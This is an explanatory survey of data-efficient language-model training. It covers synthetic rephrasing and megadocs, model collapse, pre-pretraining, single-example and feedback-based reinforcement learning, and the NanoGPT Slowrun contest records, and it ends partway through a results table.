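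Q Labs' *Noise* (2026) describes a public contest for methods that train without backpropagation, which the lab opened in October 2026. Every entry trains the same 37.7-million-parameter model on the same 10 million tokens, for at most one epoch. Dust, one such method, reached a validation loss of 4.167, compared with 3.769 for backpropagation with the standard Adam optimizer. Within ten days, contestants had reached 3.676 without backpropagation. They also cut the time needed to reach a loss of 4.2 from 1.76 hours to 1.6 seconds.

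The record beats backpropagation with Adam, but it uses a better optimizer than Adam. With that same optimizer and the same text, backpropagation still reaches a lower loss, so it remains more data-efficient. Because the contest allows only one epoch, it has not tested whether alternatives to backpropagation overfit less on repeated text, where Q Labs' argument implies they would have an advantage.

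## Generating new training text from a small corpus

A language model can rewrite a document in another style, turn it into questions and answers, describe how the things in it are connected, or spell out the reasoning behind it. Training on a mix of this text and the originals often works better than repeating the originals alone. On 200 million tokens of web text, the best recipe of this kind has a data multiplier of 1.80. However, the model that writes the new text has usually learned from far more text than the small corpus contains, so part of the gain comes from that other text.

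### Why rewriting can help at all

Rewriting a corpus adds no information about the world. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, express this with a theorem called the data processing inequality:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D)

X stands for the facts to be learned, D for the corpus and Z for the trained model. I measures how much information one of them contains about another. However the training works, the model can't contain more information about the facts than the corpus does.

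But the distillation results showed that ordinary training leaves some of this information unused. According to *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024), a model has to see a fact in hundreds or thousands of different forms to learn it. A model trained on "A is B" also struggles with "B is A". Suppose one page of a town history says that Ilse Brandt designed the harbor bridge, and another says that the bridge opened in 1931. A generated sentence saying that Brandt's bridge opened in 1931 adds no fact, but it states a relation that the student might never have inferred. Another sentence could start with the bridge and end with Brandt, which prepares the student for questions that name the bridge and ask who designed it.

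Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the classical theory misses this because it assumes a learner with unlimited computation, which already knows anything it could deduce. They define epiplexity as the structure that a learner with limited computation can extract from data. A rough estimate is the area between the training loss curve and its final level. This area is small for random noise, where the loss never falls, and for trivial text, where it falls at once. Computation can increase epiplexity. The program AlphaZero, for example, learned superhuman play by training on games it generated from a short set of rules.

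### Rephrasing web pages

In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Maini, Seto and colleagues used Mistral-7B, an open instruction-following model, to paraphrase web passages of up to 300 tokens. The prompts asked for language a toddler could understand, a style like Wikipedia's, terse and difficult prose, or questions and answers. The researchers then trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on equal parts original and rephrased text.

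With 85 billion tokens of original text, adding question-and-answer versions raised the average score on eight general tests from 47.4 to 49.4 percent and made training about three times as fast. Doubling the original text instead left the score at 47.3 percent. Each model processed 300 billion tokens, so the smaller corpus was repeated only about 3.5 times, and at that level repetition is nearly as good as new text. The experiment therefore shows more about the value of cleaner text in a useful format than about how to overcome a shortage of text.

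About 40 percent of the improvement came from one test, TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Maini and colleagues suggest that Mistral corrected some misconceptions as it rephrased the text, which would mean it added knowledge from its own training. The new models were slightly worse at predicting the original kind of web text.

Generating the 85 billion tokens took about 25,000 GPU-hours, more than training one of the 1.3-billion-parameter models. But a developer can train many models on the same text. A rephraser with 1.8 billion parameters also did about as well with a third of the compute.

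### Writing about pairs of entities

Continued pretraining, the further training of an existing model, works poorly when the new text is very short, so Yang, Band and colleagues first expand the text with a method called EntiGraph:

1. A language model reads a document and lists its important people, places, concepts and other entities.
2. For each pair or triple of entities, the model reads the document again and writes about how they are related in it.

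The pairs force variety. A document with 50 entities has 1,225 pairs, each of which calls for a different text.

The researchers applied this to 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to write 455 million tokens about them, 350 times the original amount. They then trained Llama 3 8B on this text and gave it 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the books, on which guessing would score 25 percent.

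| Model | Can look up the books | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | No | 39.5% |
| GPT-4 | No | 51.3% |
| Llama 3 8B with EntiGraph training | No | 56.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | 60.4% |
| Llama 3 8B with EntiGraph training | Yes | 62.6% |

Further training on the original books made Llama slightly worse. Training on paraphrases improved it, but much more slowly than training on EntiGraph's text. However, the comparison included only 38 million tokens of paraphrases, and none were in the question-and-answer style.

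A simplified model explains the gain and its limit. In it, a student memorizes only the relations it reads, and the generator adds relations implied by chains of stated ones. With 100 entities and 3 percent of the possible relations stated, chains connect roughly 90 percent of all pairs. Accuracy rises quickly at first, then roughly with the logarithm of the amount of generated text, and finally levels off because the generator cannot connect entities that the corpus leaves unconnected.

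### Learning relations between documents

EntiGraph works within one document at a time and depends on a strong outside model. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids both limits. It first trains a model on the scarce corpus in the ordinary way. It then finds pairs of similar documents and trains the model to write the second document of each pair when given the first. The model writes new documents from randomly chosen originals, and a fresh model trains on the originals and the new documents together.

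To predict the second document, the generator has to infer what the two have in common. In the experiment, it turned a forum post about San Diego coffeehouses into an essay on espresso machines and, in another attempt, into a promotional piece comparing San Diego with New York. Ordinary training treats documents as independent and does not require the model to find connections between them.

The researchers tested the method with 3-billion-parameter models and a corpus of 10 billion unique tokens. The baseline model trained on the corpus 20 times, for a total of 200 billion tokens. The new method used the same total, made up of 75 billion generated tokens and 12.5 passes over the original corpus. A third model, called the oracle, trained on 200 billion fresh tokens. A larger experiment used a corpus of 50 billion tokens, 125 billion generated tokens and an oracle corpus of 482 billion tokens.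 The table gives the share of the oracle's improvement that the method achieved.

| Measure | 10 billion unique tokens | 50 billion unique tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on six question tests | 42% | 48% |
| Perplexity on web text | 52% | 17% |
| Perplexity on stories (LAMBADA) | 46% | 14% |
| Perplexity on exam questions (MMLU) | 71% | 120% |

The smaller experiment gives consistent evidence of a substantial gain. In the larger one, even the oracle improved little on the baseline, so these percentages come from small differences and are less reliable. Neither budget includes the computation used to train the generator and write the new text.

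The new documents also contained more errors than the originals. An automated check found false statements in 15.1 percent of those generated from the smaller corpus and 8.7 percent of those from the larger one, compared with 1.8 percent of real documents. The method worked despite these errors, but a model could learn some of them.

### Synthetic megadocs

The three methods above produce many separate documents, which training then shuffles. In March 2026, *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* proposed joining all the text generated from one original into a single long document, in one of two ways:

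- **Stitched rephrasing** puts all the paraphrases of a document one after another, with the original at the end.
- **Latent thoughts** divides the original into equal pieces. At each break, the generator inserts background knowledge and reasoning that lead from the text before the break to the text after it.

The experiments trained a 300-million-parameter student model, starting from 200 million tokens of web text. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generated up to 32 paraphrases or explanations per document. With 32, a stitched megadoc averages about 24,000 tokens, nearly six times the student's context length. The baseline's number of epochs and weight decay were already tuned, so the gains below are in addition to those from good regularization. Loss was measured on ordinary web text, not on text resembling the generator's output.

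| Method, 32 generations per document | Data multiplier | Gain on three question tests | Passes over the original text | Share of training on the generated stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate paraphrases | 1.48 | 5 points | 16 | 75% |
| Stitched rephrasing | 1.64 | 6 points | 32 | 90% |
| Latent thoughts | 1.80 | 9 points | 32 | 90% |

With separate paraphrases, the loss fell from 3.55 to 3.41 and had nearly stopped falling at 32 paraphrases per document. The better megadoc method's advantage over separate paraphrases grew from 0.02 at four generations per document to 0.07 at 32. This seems to be mainly because megadocs allow about five times as many training steps before the student overfits. When the researchers trained megadocs with the settings that were best for separate paraphrases, the advantage remained but no longer grew. The best settings found for both megadoc methods were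 at the upper limits of the search, so longer training might help further.

Putting the original text after its paraphrases worked better than putting it before them. The researchers suspect that reconstructing a detailed original from looser paraphrases is harder and more useful than the reverse.

Generated text also adds to the benefit of averaging models. All three methods lowered the estimated loss of an ensemble of unlimited size by at least 0.12. Distilling a model into another of the same size did not lower this loss, which suggests that distillation provides much the same benefit as ensembling, while paraphrases and explanations provide a different one.

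### How much of the gain is borrowed

Llama 3 models learned from about 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times the 200 million in the megadoc student's corpus. When such a model explains a web page, it can add facts and reasoning that the page doesn't contain. The multiplier of 1.80 includes only the student's 200 million tokens, so it measures the gain for a developer who already has a capable generator, not how efficiently the whole system learned.

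| Result | Generator | Borrowed data |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased web pages | Mistral-7B | Yes |
| EntiGraph | GPT-4 Turbo | Yes |
| Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining | A model trained only on the scarce corpus | No |
| Megadocs | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Yes |

Other recipes borrow even more heavily. *RePro* (2025) lists two that use Llama models with 70 billion parameters to rewrite or edit web text.

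It is hard to say how much of each gain comes from what the generating model already knew, but there is evidence that not all of it does. The student trained on EntiGraph's text scored higher than GPT-4 did without access to the books, so it must have learned something from the books. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* also reports that training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on its own paraphrases of the same books raised its accuracy by 16.6 points, compared with at most 3.5 from repeating the originals. No stronger model was involved, but Llama's skill at paraphrasing came from its earlier training on trillions of tokens.

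The megadoc researchers offer another argument that the gain doesn't come only from a stronger teacher. If it did, they reason, it should shrink as the student catches up, but a student with 1.5 billion parameters gained more from the generated text than one with 300 million. This is weak evidence, because both students were far behind the teacher and the larger one may have learned more of what the teacher added.

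A more capable generator helps only up to a point. In the experiments with the books, paraphrases from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model were useless or harmful, while going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters helped little. A model trained on 200 million tokens can't follow a prompt to paraphrase, so the megadoc experiments needed an outside model. Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining is the clearest evidence that generated documents can help without data from outside the corpus, but its smallest corpus had 10 billion tokens.

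### When training on model output does harm

A common objection is that models get worse when they train on other models' output, which is called model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when each generation of models trains only on the output of earlier ones, but reports that a large enough share of real data prevents it.

*Context Collapse* (2026) describes how rare material disappears first when models train on text generated by earlier models. Suppose one document in 10,000 mentions a certain fact, and a perfect model of the corpus generates 10,000 new documents. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is 37 percent. If none does, and the next model trains only on the new documents, the fact is lost permanently. Over five such generations, the chance of losing it rises to about 73 percent. If the originals stay in the training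 set, every later model still trains on a document that mentions the fact.

Li and colleagues argue that a model can improve from synthetic data only if training includes an outside signal, such as a proof checker, a test suite or a fixed teacher. Without one, each model can contain at most as much information as the last. They observed this in a model that judged whether answers met certain requirements. When it was repeatedly trained on its own judgments, it accepted fewer and fewer of the same answers.

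This condition is stricter than necessary when the original corpus stays in the training set, because the limit is then the information in the corpus rather than in the previous model. Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining and the chain distillation in q0 both work this way.

In the experiments on scarce text, it was important to keep the original text in training, as it was for the distilled students of Kim and colleagues. With two stitched paraphrases per document, the megadoc student reached a loss of 3.46 when training also included a separate stream of original text and 3.52 when it didn't. Maini and colleagues found that dropping the original web text made predictions worse on several kinds of writing.

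*Context Collapse* cites a proof that a synthetic share of 0.1 percent can stop a model from improving further. But studies of collapse often use a demanding comparison. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as much higher error than training on the same amount of natural data would produce. Generated text can cause collapse by this definition and still be better than a twentieth pass over the originals, which is the alternative when no more natural text exists.

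The danger is greater when developers add model output without knowing it. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that remedies for collapse assume the developer controls the process, knows the generator or has labels for the data. All three assumptions may be false for text collected from the web.

### Artificial sequences before real text

Another approach, called pre-pretraining, trains the model on artificial sequences before training it on the corpus. Researchers hope the model will learn general skills, such as tracking nested structure or looking back for a value, and then need less text to learn a language. They have tried strings of correctly nested brackets and the successive states of cellular automata, which are grids whose cells change according to a fixed rule. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) adds music and protein sequences.

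*Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether training on artificial sequences is a good use of computation. It gave each method 10^18 FLOPs and 100 million tokens of web text, the same amount of text as in the Slowrun benchmark's fixed data set. Spending 1, 5 or 10 percent of the computation on artificial sequences always gave a higher loss than spending all of it on repeated passes over the real text. The sequences also didn't lower the loss when text was plentiful, or when a model with 881 million parameters trained on 50 billion tokens.

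Earlier studies reported clear gains, but a weak baseline explains at least one of them. Stern and colleagues reproduced an experiment in which cellular automata lowered perplexity by 5.4 percent. They then initialized the model's token representations with smaller random numbers. This change alone improved the baseline by 9.0 percent and removed the automata's advantage.

Artificial sequences did help when training on them was added to a fixed amount of training on real text. With 50 million or 100 million real tokens, both the bracket and automata sequences beat the best baseline, but by 1 billion tokens the benefit was gone. Models therefore learn something useful from the sequences, but when computation is limited, they learn more from repeating real text.

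One possible reason is forgetting, since the models got worse at predicting the artificial sequences as soon as training on real text began. Mixing the sequences into every batch prevented this but did not significantly improve predictions of real text. The researchers had not tuned those runs, so a better mixture might still help.

### One model writes exercises for another

People designed the sequences in these experiments. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), mainly from Tel Aviv University and Stanford, instead let one model learn to produce exercises for another. Both models start from random parameters and never train on natural data. One model, the generator, writes short computer programs. The other, the learner, trains to predict the programs' output one byte at a time.

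The generator's reward depends on how its output would change the learner's parameters. The reward is high if the change lines up with the direction in which those parameters have moved over the second half of training so far. Output that the learner already predicts well gets a low reward because it causes almost no change, and random output gets a low reward because it causes changes in unrelated directions. Rewarding difficulty would fail because random bytes are as difficult as possible and teach nothing.

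As self-play continued, the learner got better at predicting text, images, music, speech and computer code that it had never seen. Progress was much slower when programs were chosen at random. The generator produced the Fibonacci sequence by round 512, while random choice would take more than 53,000 rounds on average. But on text and code, a hand-designed artificial grammar worked better than self-play.

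Cowsik and colleagues explain the results by splitting the data term of the Chinchilla law in two:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

D_c is the amount of information about particular facts, words and conventions, and D_u is the amount of general structure that many kinds of data share. Self-play increases only D_u. Xinhua's *Study finds AI can learn without real-world data* (2026) reports that the researchers stress the method can't teach facts about the world. They hope it will help later models learn more efficiently from real data.

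They have not tested that hope. All their models had fewer than 25 million parameters, and none was later trained on real text, so the method has no measured data multiplier yet. The forgetting that Stern and colleagues observed is a reason for doubt, because skills learned from programs might also fade once training on real text begins.

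## Learning from few labelled examples and few trials

After pretraining on text, developers usually train a language model further on specific tasks. At this stage, the scarce resource is labeled examples or attempts, because someone has to write or check the answer to each example, and each attempt takes computation or, for a robot, real time. A well-pretrained model can improve a lot with very few labels. In 2025, training on a single mathematics problem doubled a small model's score on a standard test. But this took over a million attempts, and most of the improvement did not depend on having the right answer. Methods from 2026 learn more from each attempt by using written feedback as well as a pass or fail result.

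### How much one reward can teach

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The score, called the reward, is often just pass or fail. If the model passes with probability p, the result carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. The maximum is 1 bit, at a success rate of 50 percent. At 1 percent, the average is only about 0.08 bits. A success then carries 6.6 bits, but it comes once in 100 attempts, and each expected failure carries about 0.014.

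A worked solution contains far more information. If a model's loss on a 1,000-token solution averages 0.5 nats per token, the solution contains about 720 bits that the model could not predict, though many of them concern wording rather than reasoning. A teacher model's probabilities at each token, as used in distillation, provide still more detail.

A single reward also doesn't show which parts of an attempt were good or bad. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, has the model attempt each problem several times and subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. If two of eight attempts pass, each of those two gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. As *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) points out, every token in an attempt gets the same credit, whether or not it affected the result.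 If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

| Success rate | Information per attempt | Chance that eight attempts all get the same result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bit | 1% |
| 20% | 0.72 bits | 17% |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 43% |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 92% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 99% |

Very easy tasks are as uninformative as very hard ones, so a model learns about as much from a task it solves 90 percent of the time as from one it solves 10 percent of the time. Developers can therefore get more from each attempt by choosing tasks that the model solves about half the time and replacing them as it improves.

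### Two hours of Atari

The Atari 100k benchmark tests how well agents learn to play video games from few trials. An agent may take only 100,000 actions in each of 26 games, or about two hours of play per game. Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 percent and a human tester gets 100 percent.

EfficientZero, which Ye, Liu and colleagues introduced in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), reached a mean human-normalised score of 194 percent and a median of 109 percent. DQN, an earlier agent, needed about 500 times as much play for similar results. EfficientZero learns a model of each game and uses it to plan moves. Points are rare in many games, so it also learns to predict its own internal representation of the next screen, which gives it something to learn from at every step. It also reuses old games, recomputing their training targets as the network improves.

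*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) introduced BBF, an agent that reached human-level scores without planning. BBF used a much larger network than earlier agents of its type. It made eight updates per action, each on 32 stored moments, so it used each moment about 256 times on average. To limit overfitting, it applied weight decay and, every 40,000 updates, replaced the weights in the last layers with random values and moved the other weights halfway toward random values. It then relearned from its stored experience. Later methods for training on limited text combine the same elements.

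### A thousand worked solutions

Language models start with a large advantage over these agents because they have already learned a great deal in pretraining. *s1*, by Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), tested how few worked solutions such a model needs. The researchers selected 1,000 questions for quality, difficulty and variety from a pool of 59,000, mostly in mathematics. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on step-by-step solutions to these 1,000 questions written by Google's Gemini model.

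Training on 1,000 selected questions raised the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students, from 27 to 50 percent. Training on 1,000 randomly chosen questions gave 37 percent, and training on all 59,000 gave 53. The contest has only 30 problems, so the gap between 50 and 53 percent is a single problem. The result shows that careful selection can replace most of the examples. However, the solutions came from a stronger model, so the method indirectly uses that model's training data, as many of the synthetic-text methods do.

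The number of examples a model needs varies greatly between tasks. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30 tasks from fields such as law, medicine and finance, with 50 to 5,000 labeled examples each. The model improved on some tasks with just 50 examples, but hardly improved on others until it had many more. Its accuracy on a task before fine-tuning did not predict which would happen.

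Je and Raffel rescale accuracy so that 0 is the untrained result and 1 is the best attainable one. They plot it against the number of examples on a logarithmic scale and use the area under the curve, A, as their measure of data efficiency. They approximate the curve by

f(x) = x^((1−A)/A)

where x runs from 0 to 1 along the logarithmic scale. With A = 0.8, reaching 90 percent of the possible improvement takes about 270 examples. With A = 0.5, it takes about 2,100.

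To predict A from 32 labeled examples, the method measures how similarly different examples would change the model's parameters. The 32 are drawn from the 10 percent of examples on which the model is least confident. If most pairs would produce similar changes, learning one example helps with the others, and the task needs few labels. The predictions had an average error of 8.6 percent and would typically have saved hundreds of labels per task. Their correlation with the true values was moderate, at 0.675, so the method is better for budgeting labels than for precise forecasts.

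### Training on a single problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model pretrained heavily on mathematics, on a single problem. Each training batch contained 128 copies of the problem, and the model attempted each copy eight times, making 1,024 attempts per step for up to 2,000 steps.

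Training on the best single problem raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 36.0 to 73.6 percent, the same score as training on 1,209 problems. The researchers had ranked the problems using a preliminary run on the full 1,209, so finding the best one required more than one label. But the choice mattered little, since 12 of the 14 problems they report on individually raised the score by 28 to 38 points.

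One of the most effective problems is to find the wind speed that produces a certain pressure on a sail. The untrained model usually got every step right except, sometimes, the last, which is to take the cube root of 2,048. That root is about 12.7, but the answer key has 12.8, so training rewarded a slightly wrong answer.

Within 100 steps, the model was solving its one training problem almost every time. Test scores kept rising long afterward, by an average of 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 for the best training problem, even though the reward carried almost no information by then. Much of the late progress from training on the sail problem depended on an entropy bonus, which encourages varied output. Without it, the model improved little after step 150. Overfitting appeared only after more than 1,400 steps. The model then surrounded its correct calculation for the sail problem with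 multilingual gibberish, but its answers to test problems stayed readable and accurate.

This uses very few labels but many trials. Two thousand steps amount to about 2 million attempts, far more than anyone could collect from a robot or a slow experiment.

### Turning feedback into token-level targets

Learning from fewer attempts requires more information from each one. A program that fails a test often produces an error message as well as a zero. In January 2026, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which turns such messages into a target for every token:

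1. The model attempts a problem without help.
2. The test program returns feedback, such as a report of a division by zero.
3. The same model, now given the feedback, recomputes the probability of each token in its original attempt.
4. Training moves the model's unaided predictions toward the ones it made with the feedback.

The model thus acts as its own teacher, using its ability to learn from information in a prompt. The credit for a token is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability with feedback to its probability without. Suppose a function should return the numbers up to but not including n, and the model wrongly includes n. If the feedback lowers the probability of the faulty token from 0.8 to 0.1, that token's credit is −2.1. Tokens that the feedback does not affect get about zero. The model generates no new text in step 3, so this step adds little computation.

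Hübotter and colleagues compared SDPO with a well-tuned version of GRPO on 131 programming problems, using a model with 8 billion parameters. Accuracy rose from 27.9 percent to 48.8 percent with SDPO and 41.2 percent with GRPO, and SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter of the attempts. They trained and scored the models on the same problems, although scoring used additional hidden tests. The comparison is fair, but it is weaker evidence of how well the models would solve new problems.

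Giving each token its own credit explains only part of SDPO's gain over GRPO. SDPO still beat GRPO when the researchers averaged its credit over each attempt, so that every token got the same value, as in GRPO. The score also depended on what the feedback contained. After 60 steps, SDPO scored 39.9 percent with error messages alone, 42.6 with one of the model's own correct solutions, and 48.3 with both. On science and tool-use tasks with no written feedback, SDPO used the model's successful attempts to correct its failed ones and averaged 70.2 percent, compared with 66.6 for GRPO.

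Feedback is most valuable when success is very rare. Another experiment used problems that the original model solved less than 3 percent of the time even with 64 attempts. On these problems, a pass-or-fail reward carries about 0.006 bits per attempt, and GRPO cannot start learning until the first success. SDPO trained on the feedback from each failure, which made it as likely to find a solution as repeated sampling with three times as many attempts.

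SDPO depends on a model that can recognize its own mistakes. Its advantage shrank with smaller models, and with one 1.5-billion-parameter model it did worse than GRPO. Mixing the two kinds of credit helped the weakest model but slightly hurt stronger ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) points out that judging tokens one at a time can miss an early decision that causes trouble only much later, so its method adds a term for later consequences.

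Other methods train on a corrected answer instead of rescoring the failed one. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) has the model revise its answer after a critique, then trains it to give the revised answer on the first try. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) uses an editor to correct only the faulty passage and trains the model on that passage alone. This provides the most training data early on, when failures are common and complete successes are rare.

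### Agents that learn from failed attempts

Agents take many actions, such as opening web pages or calling other programs, before they learn whether they succeeded. Attempts are slow and most fail, so efficiency has become a practical concern for companies. *Customizing multiturn AI agents with reinforcement learning*, from Amazon Web Services AI Labs, describes raising agents' success rates with relatively small training sets. Golatkar's later post on Amazon Science's blog, *Toward sample-efficient agentic post-training* (November 2026), gives five lessons on helping agents learn more from each training run.

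One way to reuse a failed attempt is to change the goal. If an agent asked to book a morning flight books an evening one, the record of its actions is a correct example of booking an evening flight. *AgentHER* (2026) relabels failures this way. Ordinary training on successes discards 60 to 75 percent of attempts, so relabeling made the training set about 3.7 times as large. On new tasks, relabeling improved results by 7.6 to 11.4 percent over training on successes alone. Processing 3,000 attempts cost $2.98. On one web-browsing benchmark, about 3 percent of the new labels were still wrong.

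*AgentBrew* (2026) also rewrites the instruction, but first deletes the agent's written reasoning, which refers to the original goal and may contradict what happened. It then gives more weight to the actions that contributed most to the new goal. *MURPHY* (2025) leaves the goal unchanged and credits a failed coding attempt if its error message led to a later success. This raised first-try accuracy by up to 6 points over earlier methods, though training took more compute because the attempts were longer.

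A more informative reward can help a robot learn more from fewer trials. *Agentic-VLA* (2026) trained a robot-control model on long tasks, starting from a success rate of 85.8 percent. A pass-or-fail reward raised the rate to 87.7 percent after 2,100 rounds of training, and a reward for partial progress raised it to 91.3 percent after 1,850 rounds. The full method, which also adapts the reward, uses language to guide exploration and draws on stored experience, reached 98.1 percent after 700 rounds. The full method needed 22,400 attempts to reach its target, compared with 53,800 for an earlier method.

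### Teaching new skills or bringing out old ones

The answer to one sail problem can't contain the geometry and number theory that MATH500 tests, so most of the ability gained after training on it must have come from pretraining, unless the model built new skills through practice. If pretraining is the source, the benefit should depend on the starting model, and it does. Wang and colleagues trained six models on the sail problem alone and on the full set of 1,209 problems. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

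| Starting model | Before | After one problem | After 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6% | 35.0% | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4% | 40.2% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 35.6% | 37.1% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4% | 44.3% | 49.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5% | 19.0% | 19.8% |

The two mathematics models that had not been trained to follow instructions improved most from training on one problem. This raised the smaller one's score almost to where its instruction-trained version started. Llama improved little even when trained on all 1,209 problems. With both one problem and the full set, part of the improvement came from models learning to present a final answer in a format the scoring program could read.

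How much a model learns from worked solutions also depends on its pretraining. In *LIMO* (2025), Ye, Huang and colleagues trained two generations of 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on the same 817 solutions. The newer model scored 57 percent on the AIME, while the older one scored about 10 percent.

Controls with wrong or missing answers measure how much the reward itself contributed. These are Wang and colleagues' MATH500 scores for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with different answer keys for the sail problem:

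| Training | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| Answer key of 12.8 | 74.8% |
| Answer key of 12.7 | 73.4% |
| Answer key of 4, an error the model sometimes makes | 57.0% |
| Answer key of 929725, which the model never produces | 64.4% |
| Entropy bonus only, no reward | 63.4% |

Encouraging varied output without any reward produced 27 of the 39 points gained with the original key. An unreachable answer did about as well, since the reward was then always zero. But the reward did matter. A nearly correct key added about 11 points to the result with no reward, and a wrong answer that the model could learn took away 6. (All these scores are slightly generous, because the researchers report each run's best result on the test.)

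Random rewards can also raise a model's benchmark score. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random and raised its MATH500 score by 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards did little for the Llama and OLMo families of open models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) presents evidence that many MATH500 problems were in Qwen2.5's pretraining data. In its tests on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. Large gains on MATH500 from Qwen models are therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning taught them anything new.

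Another test gives the original model many attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues applied this test in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). Trained models did better with one attempt, but as the number of attempts grew, the original models caught up and then solved more problems. Training had made the models more likely to produce solutions that the original models could already reach, without widening the range of problems they could solve.

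Agents seem to be different. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) ran the same kind of test on tasks with many steps, including navigation and programming. The trained models stayed ahead of the original models as the number of attempts grew, with three training algorithms and several kinds of model. One plausible reason is that small improvements at each step multiply over a long task. An agent that gets each of 50 steps right 80 percent of the time completes the task about once in 70,000 attempts, while one that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes it about once in 13. Reinforcement learning can therefore make long tasks practical that the original model would almost never finish, even if it could already do each step.

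## Measured gains on web text, molecules, DNA and crystals

Contestants in the NanoGPT Slowrun, a public contest, have combined many of these methods on one small set of web text. Between February and June 2026, the best data multiplier over a standard recipe rose from about 4 to about 13. The winning methods use on the order of 100 times as much computation as the standard runs they match. In November, Q Labs applied a similar recipe to other kinds of data and reported multipliers of up to 56 for molecules and 24 for DNA and crystals. All these gains come from small data sets and are partly due to weak baselines.

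### The rules of the contest

Q Labs opened the Slowrun in February 2026. Every entry trains on the same 100 million tokens from FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages, and the lowest validation loss, measured on 10 million other tokens, wins. Contestants can use any model and training method, and there is no time limit. In the NanoGPT speedrun, by contrast, text is unlimited and the fastest run wins. According to Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), speedruns also improve data efficiency, since using less text saves time, but they filter out methods that learn more by training slowly.

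Three of the four tracks have a time limit of 15 minutes, one hour or two hours on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. The unlimited track has a practical ceiling of 64 GPUs for a week. A small model from nanochat, the open-source reference recipe, takes about 30 seconds to make one pass over the text. The one-hour track therefore allows about 100 times as much computation as that pass, and the unlimited track about 100,000 times as much.

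Q Labs modeled the opening entry on the work of Kim and colleagues. It first compared optimizers, the rules that turn each batch's corrections into parameter updates, and found that Muon did better than the usual AdamW and two others. A model with 2.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 1.4 billion without strong regularization, but better with weight decay of 1.6 and 10 percent dropout. The larger model trained in 47 minutes for about $12 and reached a loss of 3.402.

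### The records from February to June 2026

The table shows results from the unlimited track. The multipliers come from reading each loss off the nanochat curve published with *q0*, so they are all on the same scale. GPU-hours are the training time multiplied by the number of GPUs.

| Date | Main change | Loss | Data multiplier | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 26 | One large model with strong regularization | 3.402 | 3.9 | 6 |
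| February 27 | Eight such models averaged | 3.264 | 5.2 | 54 |
| March 2 | New activation function, lookup tables replaced | 3.218 | 5.8 | 55 |
| March 4 | Links from early to late layers, gates on attention | 3.185 | 6.4 | 57 |
| March 5 | Each model trained 1.5 times as long | 3.166 | 6.9 | 85 |
| March 7 | Each model also learns from the previous one | 3.126 | 8.0 | 128 |
| March 13 | Ten models, with some layers looped | 3.089 | 8.9 | 309 |
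| March 18 | Twelve models, distillation setting changed | 3.081 | 9.1 | 341 |
| March 19 | More looping, larger models | 3.045 | 10.1 | 704 |
| March 31 | Twenty models, probabilities averaged instead of logits | 3.024 | 11.0 | 1,470 |
| April 23 | Extra prediction task, new attention and optimizer, more models | 3.001 | 12.1 | 2,176 |
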